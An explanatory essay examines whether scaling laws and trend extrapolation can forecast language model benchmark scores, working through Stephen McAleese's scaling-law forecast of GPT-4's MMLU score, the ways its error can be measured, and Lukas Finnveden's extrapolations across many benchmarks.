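# Can scaling laws and trend extrapolation predict language model performance in the short term?

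## Scaling laws, benchmarks and how a forecast is scored

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next in it. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to know beforehand how good it will be. They can estimate this in two ways. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of text and computing used to train it. Trend extrapolation extends a line through past results into the future. In March 2023, the writer Stephen McAleese compared his own scaling-law forecast of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the released model and concluded that such methods can predict general performance, at least in the short term.

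Much hangs on what "performance" and "short term" mean here, and on what a forecast has to beat before it deserves credit.

### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, a little at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

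Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, as if the model were choosing among a little over seven equally likely tokens.

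Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP. A simple rule connects it to the other quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four. For GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule is a good approximation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in more detail for six model sizes, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

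### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to their final losses. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the large model that they then built on their findings:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

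For GPT-3 the second term is 0.061 and the third is 0.251, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or about 2.00. Doubling GPT-3's parameters would lower the predicted loss by about 0.013, while doubling its training text would use the same extra compute and lower it by about 0.044.

Under the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would instead increase both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested their law by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan partly to his team's use of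 the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) puts more weight on the team's decisions to leave out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and to study mostly small models.

The formulas also differ in shape, because Kaplan's has no constant floor. When text is plentiful, it reduces to (8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.076, so each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, however large the model gets. For a model of GPT-3's size it gives about 1.60, which is below the Chinchilla floor. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the teams used different texts and split them into tokens differently, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on such choices. The 2.00 for GPT-3 depends on them too. It is the loss to expect from a model of that size trained with DeepMind's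 recipe on DeepMind's text, and OpenAI never measured it.

The published constants have been disputed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding, and a fitting procedure that stopped too early, had distorted the original values. Their version is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3, so the correction hardly matters there, but it matters more for larger training runs. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, nearly 400 times GPT-3's compute, the original law gives a loss of 1.80 and the refitted one 1.88. Under the refitted law, no model could reach 1.80, however large, because the constant term alone is 1.8172.

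Developers today often depart from the Chinchilla ratio of roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model takes less compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained on far more text than the ratio calls for. An outsider who knows only a new model's training compute therefore cannot safely infer its size.

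### From loss to a test score

Most people care more about whether a model can answer medical questions or write working code than about its loss. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark that comes up most in this debate is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25%.

None of the formulas above contains a benchmark score. To forecast one, a forecaster first predicts loss from compute (or from N and D), then predicts the score from loss, using a second formula fitted on models whose loss and score are both known. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, point out that the errors of the two steps compound, and propose predicting the score directly from compute instead.

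Models with similar calculated losses can have very different benchmark scores. The Chinchilla law gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.002, Gopher 1.993 and Chinchilla 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues report MMLU scores of 43.9%, 60.0% and 67.6% for the three models. From GPT-3 to Gopher, the calculated loss falls by 0.009 and the score rises by 16 points. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the loss falls by six times as much, but the score rises by less than 8 points. Part of the explanation must be that the law has no term for the quality of the training text or for any other difference between OpenAI's training recipe and DeepMind's. Measuring each model's loss directly would help only if the same text were used to test them all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse which of two training datasets appears to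 give better results on a task.

The shape of the link matters as well. The simplest choice is a straight line, but a score cannot pass 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls much below chance. Many researchers therefore prefer a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near the chance level, steepens, and flattens towards a ceiling. An invented four-option test shows the difference. Suppose that its scores follow a sigmoid from 25% to 100% as compute grows, and that a forecaster extends a straight line through the last two results each time:

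| Compute, relative to the first model | Actual score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | – |
| 10 | 49% | – |
| 100 | 76% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 103% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 110% |

The line's predictions are too low while the curve steepens and impossibly high once the curve flattens. Over a short stretch in the middle, they would be quite accurate.

Lourie and colleagues count the sigmoid among the shapes that are hard to extrapolate, partly because results from its flat lower part are little help in predicting where the steep part begins. The extreme case is an emergent ability, which is close to absent in small models and appears in larger ones. The ceiling is uncertain too, since some benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. To put tests with different chance levels on one scale, Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance score and divide by the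 difference between 100% and chance. On that scale, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes about 25%.

Average performance across tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On others, scores fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. McAleese's claim about "general performance" is therefore easier to defend than a claim about any particular skill would be.

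### Forecasts, back-tests and later fits

People use the word "predict" for three different things. The most demanding is a forecast in advance, which Gass and Harris (2001), in *Ex ante forecasts*, define as one made without any knowledge of the period it concerns. The second is a back-test, in which the analyst already has the outcome but fits the method only to earlier data and then measures the error. Clements (2005) gives the example of a forecast of Britain's 1997 general election made years afterwards from what people knew at the end of 1996. The third is a later fit, in which the analyst draws a curve through all the points, including the one of interest.

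A formula's close fit to known results is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, showed this with the Chinchilla law and its original data. When they fitted the formula to the whole dataset, it described the losses well, even for the largest runs. Its predictions for the high-compute runs were clearly worse when they fitted it to the low-compute runs alone. The largest run it had to predict used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula likewise accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss across one large set of training runs, but its errors are roughly two to three times larger outside the range of the fitted data than within it.

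Back-tests are better evidence but not quite as good as real forecasts, because the analyst usually chose the formula, benchmarks and models with some idea of the results.

A forecast can also be wrong because of its inputs. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* notes that when a predictor is known in advance, as the date is, it makes no difference whether one forecasts before or after the event. A developer knows the training compute before a run starts, but an outsider may have to guess it, sometimes badly. An outsider's forecast can therefore fail even if the scaling law is sound, or succeed because errors in the compute estimate and the law cancel out.

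### Two meanings of "short term"

In calendar time, "short term" means months or a year or two. For a scaling law, the more natural measure is how many times more compute the predicted model uses than the largest model in the fit. A developer can train a series of small models one month and start a run with 1,000 times their compute the next, so a forecast only a month ahead can still require extrapolating over a large increase in compute.

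A forecast can also go wrong when both distances are small. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score any model would reach by later dates. Hoffmann and colleagues report average forecasts of 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, with less than twice GPT-3's compute. The training recipe had changed, which no one could have inferred from a date or a FLOP count.

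### Four ways to score a miss

Suppose a model scores 70% on one test and 28% on a harder one. A forecaster predicts that the next model will score 90% and 30% respectively, and it scores 95% and 35%. Both forecasts are five percentage points too low, but whether they are equally good depends on the measure.

| Measure | Forecast 90%, result 95% | Forecast 30%, result 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 5 | 5 |
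| Percent error (miss divided by result) | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Predicted wrong answers divided by actual ones | 10/5 = 2.0 | 70/65 = 1.08 |
| Share of the "no change" error removed | 80% | 29% |

The first forecast looks much better than the second by percent error, but worse by the ratio of error rates, because the forecaster expected twice as many mistakes as the model made. Near the top of a scale, this ratio is often more useful, since people who rely on the model's answers care how often it is wrong. But it is also sensitive there to errors in the answer key. If 3% of the key is faulty, so that the real ceiling is 97%, the avoidable error rates are 7% (forecast) and 2% (actual), and the ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.5.

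The last row compares the forecast with a naive baseline, the prediction that the new model will score the same as the old one. On the first test, this baseline misses by 25 points, and the forecast reduces that error by 20 points. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, treats testing against reasonable alternatives as basic to evaluating a forecast. Those alternatives can be hard to beat. The forecasting journal Foresight (2025) reports that surprisingly few entrants in a 2024 forecasting competition beat the no-change forecast.

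For language models, "no change" is probably too easy a baseline to beat, since developers rarely release a new flagship that is no better than the last. A fairer baseline is to assume that the next model will gain as many points as the last one did. If the scores on the first test had gone from 54% to 70%, this rule would predict 86% and miss by nine points. The forecaster's five-point miss would then remove 44% of the baseline's error instead of 80%.

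Armstrong's principles also include setting the criteria beforehand and collecting a large sample of forecast errors. A large sample is hard to collect here because each new model provides only one error per benchmark.

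## A public forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score from scaling laws

McAleese published his forecast, *GPT-4 Predictions*, in February 2023, about a month before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, the amount of training text or the training compute, so McAleese had to estimate them before he could apply a scaling law. He worked from hardware to training compute, from compute to model size and amount of training text, from those to a loss, and from the loss to an MMLU score.

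### From hardware to loss

McAleese assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-4 on A100s, graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia released in 2020. An A100 can theoretically perform 312 trillion operations per second in the number format suited to training. Real training runs reach about half of that, so he assumed 160 trillion. He had less evidence for the number of GPUs and the length of the run. Microsoft had announced in May 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. McAleese assumed that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 GPUs for one to six months.

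He combined these ranges in Squiggle, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. The median was 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times GPT-3's training compute, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 3.2 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The median corresponds to about 5,500 GPUs running for two and a half months.

McAleese estimated the model's size using the Chinchilla law, under which GPT-3 had too many parameters and too little training text for its compute. With 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP, the best size would be somewhere between 175 and 280 billion parameters. This was consistent with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement at a meetup that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, would use far more compute and would handle only text. McAleese's best guess was 200 billion parameters, but he used GPT-3's 175 billion in the calculation. He also used 4 trillion training tokens, about 13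 times as many as GPT-3 had.

These inputs don't quite match his compute estimate. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is three quarters of his median estimate.

The Chinchilla formula then gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873, compared with 2.002 for GPT-3. Since both models have the same number of parameters, all the predicted improvement comes from the extra text.

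### From loss to an MMLU score

To convert the loss into a test score, McAleese used the same formula to calculate a loss for each of five models with known MMLU scores, then fitted a straight line. The models were GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and PaLM (a Google model with 540 billion). The first two columns of figures below are his. The last column comes from refitting the line to his data, which reproduces his forecast.

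| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 (forecast) | 1.873 | – | 78.9% |

The line falls by 203 percentage points per unit of loss, so a 0.01 change in loss moves the forecast by about two points. The highest MMLU score at the time was 75.2%, from a version of PaLM further trained on many tasks. McAleese concluded that GPT-4 could set a new record.

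McAleese made a second forecast in the same way. OpenAI had tested how often people could tell the writing of GPT-3 models of several sizes from a human's. He calculated a loss for each size, fitted a line to the results and predicted that people would do no better than chance with GPT-4's writing.

In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, he set out the four assumptions behind all this:

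- A scaling law can accurately calculate a model's loss from its parameters, training compute and training data.
- Loss falls as a power law when these inputs grow.
- Benchmark scores rise in a straight line as loss falls.
- GPT-4 contains no algorithmic advance that would significantly improve its performance or its efficiency in using compute and data.

The last of the four is the most demanding, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. There was also already some reason to doubt it. A reader of the February post pointed to U-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained a little further with a different objective. The extra training used 0.1% of the original compute, and the reader described it as halving PaLM's training requirements. If OpenAI had found anything similar, a formula with only N and D in it would miss the gain.

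### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored 86.4% on MMLU, so McAleese's forecast of 78.9% was 7.5 points too low. His retrospective gives the forecast as 79.4%, which would make the error 7.0 points.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders have had to estimate them. McAleese's retrospective cites an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the research group Epoch AI, about four times his own median. Epoch AI's database of large models lists 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and marks the figure as low-precision. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on the training hardware and the length of the run. For some other models it infers compute from benchmark scores, which would make the estimate useless for checking a benchmark forecast.

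McAleese's quartiles imply that he gave an outcome of this size about a one in twenty chance. Readers of the February post had warned him that his GPU range might be too low, because the 10,000-GPU machine dated from 2020 and OpenAI had since expanded it. One suggested 17,500 GPUs, which at McAleese's assumed speed would reach 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in three months.

The size may have been further off than the compute. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, July 2023) described GPT-4 as a model of more than a trillion parameters that uses only some of them at a time. The Decoder (2023) reported leaked details from the article that put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, with 16 parallel blocks of about 111 billion parameters each, and sends each token through only two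 of them. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release | around May 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| MMLU | 78.9% (later given as 79.4%) | 86.4% |
| Training compute | 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP | about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (estimate) |
| Parameters | 175 billion | about 1.8 trillion (leak) |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | about 13 trillion (leak) |
| Input | text | text and images |
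| Longest input, in tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 or 32,768, depending on the version |

McAleese called his prediction that GPT-4 would be text-only his most obvious mistake, and suggested that neglecting algorithmic advances such as image input could explain why he had underestimated the MMLU score. Image input is a doubtful explanation, because MMLU's questions are text. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 human exams with and without image input, and the score was the same on several of them, including the bar exam. Post-training can't explain the gap either, because OpenAI measured the MMLU score on the base model, before post-training. The mixture-of-experts design is a better candidate, because McAleese had explicitly predicted a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

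He also believed that he had predicted GPT-4's loss fairly accurately, but there was no measured loss to compare with his prediction of 1.873. He estimated the real value at 1.85 by running his regression backwards, from the MMLU score to loss. That estimate assumes the regression works, so it can't confirm his loss prediction. He did find one measured value in OpenAI's report, a loss of about 1.2 bits per word on the company's own program code. He converted it to 1.73 in the units of the Chinchilla formula by dividing by 0.693, but he should have multiplied, which gives 0.83. Even the corrected number would be weak evidence about his forecast, since program code is far more predictable than ordinary text.

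The forecast about GPT-4's writing remained untested. McAleese said that in his experience the text seemed indistinguishable from a person's, but he knew of no measurement.

### An 8% error or 50% more mistakes

In the retrospective, McAleese described his MMLU forecast as fairly accurate. The gap between 79.4% and 86.4% is 8.1% of the actual score. (He had first put the error at 8.7%, from a comparison of the predicted and actual improvement over GPT-3, and changed the calculation after readers challenged it.)

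A commenter objected that for a score this close to 100%, one should compare the predicted and actual error rates. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so he overestimated its errors by about 50%. The commenter thought McAleese deserved some credit but would not call the forecast fairly accurate.

McAleese replied that he had started from GPT-3's 43.9%, and that nobody could have been sure beforehand that GPT-4 would score near the top of the scale. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it doesn't settle how to measure the miss, which another exchange addressed more directly. If someone predicted 91% and the result was 99%, the difference didn't seem large to McAleese, because a student would get an A for either. The commenter replied that safe arrival rates of 99% and 99.99999% for flights also differ by less than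 one percentage point, but the first would mean a couple of dozen crashes an hour worldwide and the second about one a year.

The commenter's measure is better for judging reliability, but McAleese's is adequate for his more modest purpose of seeing how far the result lay from his line. Neither measure compares the forecast with what someone without a scaling law would have predicted, and how good the forecast looks depends heavily on that baseline.

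| Starting point | Its MMLU score | Share of the rise to 86.4% that McAleese foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model | 70.0% | 57% |
| U-PaLM, best model without tuning for such tests | 70.7% | 55% |
| Tuned PaLM, the record | 75.2% | 38% |

These shares use the more favourable 79.4%. With the 78.9% that McAleese published beforehand, the last share drops to 33%. The forecast predicted most of the rise from GPT-3, the starting point he chose, but GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then. U-PaLM is probably the fairest comparison in the table. OpenAI lists its score as the best by another developer's model under the conditions used for GPT-4, with five worked examples before each question and no special tuning. GPT-3.5 would have been the natural choice for a forecast about OpenAI's next model, but as far as McAleese knew, OpenAI first published GPT-3.5's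 MMLU score in the GPT-4 report.

The choice of scale affects the result less than the choice of starting point. McAleese predicted 32% of the gain over the previous record on a log-odds scale, instead of 38%. That scale takes the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which gives more weight to gains near the top.

A forecaster could also have assumed that the record would rise by as much as it did the last time. In McAleese's data, the last step was from PaLM's 69.3% to its tuned version's 75.2%. Adding the same 5.9 points gives 81.1%, which misses by 5.3 points. If U-PaLM's 70.7% counts as a step in between, the rule gives 79.7% and misses by 6.7. Either way, it comes slightly closer than the scaling law did, so it is hard to credit the scaling law with much here. But one result can't show that the rule is better in general, and these steps mix tuned and untuned models.

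### Would better inputs have fixed the forecast?

McAleese's compute estimate was about a quarter of the later one. He did not calculate what his method would have predicted with the later estimate, but his published tables contain everything needed to do so. The figures in the rest of this part, and the interval in the next, are new calculations from his data.

His table of compute-optimal models pairs 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the later estimate of GPT-4's compute, with 280 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. He would have chosen roughly these inputs if he had known GPT-4's compute. They give a loss of 1.834 and a predicted score of 87%, almost exactly the real one. If one accepts his formula and line, the miss came mostly from the compute input. It also came, to a smaller extent, from not using his whole compute budget. If he had used 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion,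 he would have matched his median for compute and predicted 81%.

This looks like a strong point in the method's favour, but it doesn't hold up well. McAleese used the constants that DeepMind published in 2022, and Besiroglu and colleagues later showed that those were distorted. Using their corrected constants means recalculating the loss of all five models and fitting a new line. The forecasts then come out lower:

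| Inputs | With the 2022 constants | With the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens (McAleese's forecast) | 79% | 73% |
| 175 billion, 5.4 trillion (his full compute budget) | 81% | 74% |
| 280 billion, 11 trillion (near the later compute estimate) | 87% | 79% |
| 222 billion, 13 trillion (leak, two experts) | 87% | 78% |
| 1.8 trillion, 13 trillion (leak, all parameters) | 93% | 84% |

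With the corrected constants, the better compute figure raises the forecast from 73% to 79%, which is still more than seven points too low. These constants weren't available in February 2023, so McAleese can't be faulted for not using them. But the 87% forecast was so accurate partly because of errors in the original fit.

The last two rows show that even someone who knew GPT-4's exact design would have had to decide what to enter for N. The Chinchilla law comes from dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. For a mixture of experts, N could be all the parameters or only those active for each token. (The 222 billion in the table counts the two active experts and omits any parameters that all tokens share.) The active count makes more sense for compute, because 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, fairly near Epoch AI's figure, while the full count gives a number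 about seven times too high. But that doesn't show which count is right for predicting the loss, and the choice changes the forecast by about six points.

The forecast also depends on which models are used to fit the line. GPT-J lies so far from the other four that it largely determines the slope, and its score of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. McAleese mentioned in a footnote that, according to a paper from the AI company Anthropic, MMLU scores rise very slowly in models below about 10 billion parameters and faster above that. If so, GPT-J is on the flat part of the curve, and a straight-line fit should exclude it. Without GPT-J, and with the 2022 constants, his original inputs give 83%, which is more accurate than his actual forecast, but the improved inputs give 93%, which is less accurate than the result with GPT-J included.

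A more general problem with the loss step is that it extrapolated far beyond the data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepMind's models ranged up to a little over 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Even a run that combined the two maximums would have used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. McAleese was extrapolating to nearly 90 times that compute at the least, and GPT-4 actually used over 400 times as much as the combined run. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how uncertain such long extrapolations can be. They applied the usual fitting procedure to four sets of training runs from earlier papers, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, then looked for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. When they extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for the same loss was 14 to 146 times higher on the most pessimistic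 curve than on the most optimistic one, depending on the dataset.

Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, which a more careful search can reduce, but even nearly perfect fits disagreed somewhat. In an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with errors within 1% of the best possible whose estimates of the required compute differed by a factor of 75. McAleese's single value of 1.873 does not reflect this uncertainty, which could matter a good deal, since each 0.01 of loss corresponds to two points of MMLU.

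### How much could one result show?

McAleese reported a single number for MMLU, without a range. A 95% prediction interval gives a range that should contain a new model's score 95% of the time, if the straight line is correct and the models scatter around it at random.

The calculation starts with the line's errors on the five models used to fit it. The line misses GPT-3 by almost nine points and Gopher by nearly six, and its typical error is 6.1 points. The uncertainty for GPT-4 is larger, at 8.0 points, because GPT-4's predicted loss lies beyond those of all five models and because five models don't determine a line very precisely. With so few models, the typical error is itself poorly known, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The result is 78.9% plus or minus 25.6 points, or about 53% to 104%.

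Any GPT-4 score from 55%, which is worse than Gopher's, to 100% would have been consistent with McAleese's line, so the actual score of 86.4% barely tests the method. The interval is, if anything, too narrow, because it leaves out any error in the calculated losses from the compute estimate, the Chinchilla constants or the assumption about algorithms.

An upper limit above 100% is also a sign that the line can't be right for long. The line itself reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77. The formula's floor is 1.69, so a large enough model would get an impossible score. By the original formula, 3 trillion parameters and 70 trillion tokens would be enough, at roughly 60 times GPT-4's estimated compute. In the other direction, McAleese's table gives GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, a loss of 2.58, and for that the line predicts a score of minus 65%. It can only describe a short stretch of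 the curve. (With the corrected constants the line tops out at about 98%, which looks more sensible, but nothing in the method ensures it.)

Readers could easily expect too much from such a line. One commenter on the retrospective calculated that a model with 530 billion parameters and 2.1 times GPT-4's training data should be able to reach 100% on MMLU. If the commenter took GPT-4's training data to be the 4 trillion tokens McAleese had assumed, McAleese's line gives that model about 87%.

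### The case against making such forecasts at all

In *gpt-4 prediction*, written shortly before 2023, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist declined to make numerical predictions about GPT-4's capabilities because he did not believe anyone could do so in a way that was "more than trivially informed". He considered it gambling at best, since if enough people guess, one of them will be close and will get an undeserved reputation for insight.

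His argument predates McAleese's forecast and draws largely on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that researchers had used to study how abilities change with scale. As models grew, they improved smoothly on some tasks, showed emergent abilities on some, and stayed at the same level on others. Whether a model seemed to have an ability could depend on which task researchers chose or on irrelevant details of the wording. About the only dependable trend was that more scale usually helps and almost never hurts.

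The order in which abilities appeared was no easier to predict. GPT-3 learned to translate well at a smaller scale than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic. nostalgebraist had considered predicting that GPT-4 would not understand Morse code, since no earlier GPT model did. But he expected a larger model to learn it eventually and had no reason to think GPT-4 would be too small. He argued that nobody would learn anything from the prediction, whether or not it came true.

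Most of these arguments concern particular skills, but McAleese was predicting an average over 57 subjects, so they don't show that his forecast was bound to fail. The warning about lucky guesses is harder to answer, because his forecast missed by seven points, its interval was 51 points wide, and a rule of thumb did about as well. One might expect this result even if the method had very little predictive value.

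On the other hand, we can say this only because McAleese published his numbers and how he got them. Nostalgebraist's own prediction was that GPT-4 would not be very useful, and that for at least a year businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3. He preferred not to define this too precisely and accepted that there would be no fully unambiguous way to judge it. Readers could correct any step of McAleese's forecast, and they did make corrections.

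### How short the short term was

McAleese claimed only that his results "seem to be evidence" that scaling laws and similar methods can predict general performance, at least in the short term. In the retrospective, he noted that many of his predictions were inaccurate even though GPT-4 came just one generation and less than three years after GPT-3. His forecast looked ahead over a much shorter period, since he published it a month before GPT-4's release, and OpenAI had finished training the model the previous August.

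He seems to have been wrong in thinking he could have made the same predictions in early 2021 with little loss of accuracy. He reasoned that most of his data came from 2020 and 2021, but the Chinchilla formula dates from 2022, as do the MMLU scores of Chinchilla and PaLM, the two models nearest to GPT-4 on his line. In early 2021 he would have had to use the older scaling law of Kaplan and his colleagues.

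The forecast also extrapolated less far in compute than a comparison with GPT-3 suggests. McAleese's loss figure for PaLM implies 780 billion training tokens, which means about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. His median forecast for GPT-4 was only 2.2 times that amount, whereas GPT-4 probably used about eight times as much compute as PaLM.

He expected accurate prediction to be much harder, and perhaps impossible, more than five years ahead, because algorithmic advances would have more time to accumulate. He was also cautious about predicting individual skills over shorter periods. He wrote that average performance tends to improve smoothly, but a specific ability can appear abruptly, and a straight line that works for a while may fit only a short stretch of a more complicated curve.

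## Extrapolating several benchmarks at once to PaLM-2 and GPT-4

McAleese extended one line to one test score, so luck could decide how good his method looked. More than two years earlier, Lukas Finnveden, who writes about AI forecasting, had begun extrapolating many benchmarks at once. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) took the published scores of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes on more than 20 benchmarks, in 11 categories such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and projected how larger models would do. Finnveden (2023) collected that post and two follow-ups in which he compared his curves with newer models' scores.

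### One graph for many tests

Finnveden first put all the tests on one scale, which ran from the chance level to the best score he thought possible. Krajewski and colleagues later also started their scale at chance, but ended it at 100%. When Finnveden knew how well people did on a test, he set the maximum about five points above their score, and for translation he picked a maximum that he called somewhat arbitrary. These guesses matter most for scores near the maximum. On a test with two options, a score of 87.5% becomes 75% on his scale if the maximum is 100%, but 83% if the maximum is 95%.

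He then plotted the normalised scores against each model's loss rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of scaling up. Using loss assumes that two models that predict text equally well will also do about equally well on the tests, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text. Finnveden expected some exceptions on single benchmarks and hoped that they would average out.

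He drew straight lines and sigmoids through the points. The sigmoids ran from 0% to 100% and were steepest at 50%, so he only had to fit their position and steepness. He preferred the sigmoids as a middle guess, though he thought their predictions were more likely to be too low than too high. He gave each category equal weight in the overall average because arithmetic alone had ten tests, and its sudden improvement in the largest models would otherwise have made the whole average seem to accelerate.

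Finally, Finnveden used the 2020 formulas of Kaplan and his colleagues to work out how much compute a lower loss would require. He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and said he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough.

### Why the Chinchilla law moved the forecasts forward

In his 2023 update, Finnveden replaced Kaplan's loss with the reducible part of the Chinchilla loss, which is the formula without its constant of 1.69. Even without new results, this change made his curves predict faster progress. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer can reach GPT-3's calculated loss with about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes a third of GPT-3's compute. Reaching PaLM's loss takes a little over a quarter of PaLM's compute. If test scores depend on loss, and a given loss takes less compute than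 Kaplan's team thought, then higher scores also take less compute.

For the conversion, Finnveden took each GPT-3 model's measured loss, calculated the smallest model size and amount of text that would produce it under Kaplan's law, and entered those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. He did not enter the models' actual parameters and tokens because he suspected that the small models had not been set up to benefit from so much text. The compute equivalents from the two methods differ by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself.

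### PaLM and PaLM-2

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) contains the check that comes closest to a real forecast. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and Finnveden compared its results with sigmoids he had fitted only to the GPT-3 models. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, so he inferred it from the model's size and training text.

PaLM was above the curve on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, and on the curve for common-sense reasoning and reading. It was below on question answering, on completing passages, and on the Winograd tests, which ask whom or what a pronoun refers to. The average was right on the curve, but Finnveden didn't make much of that because he had weighted the tests arbitrarily. He also pointed out that PaLM's developers claimed to have improved on GPT-3's methods, which he thought made the result look more like a slight shortfall.

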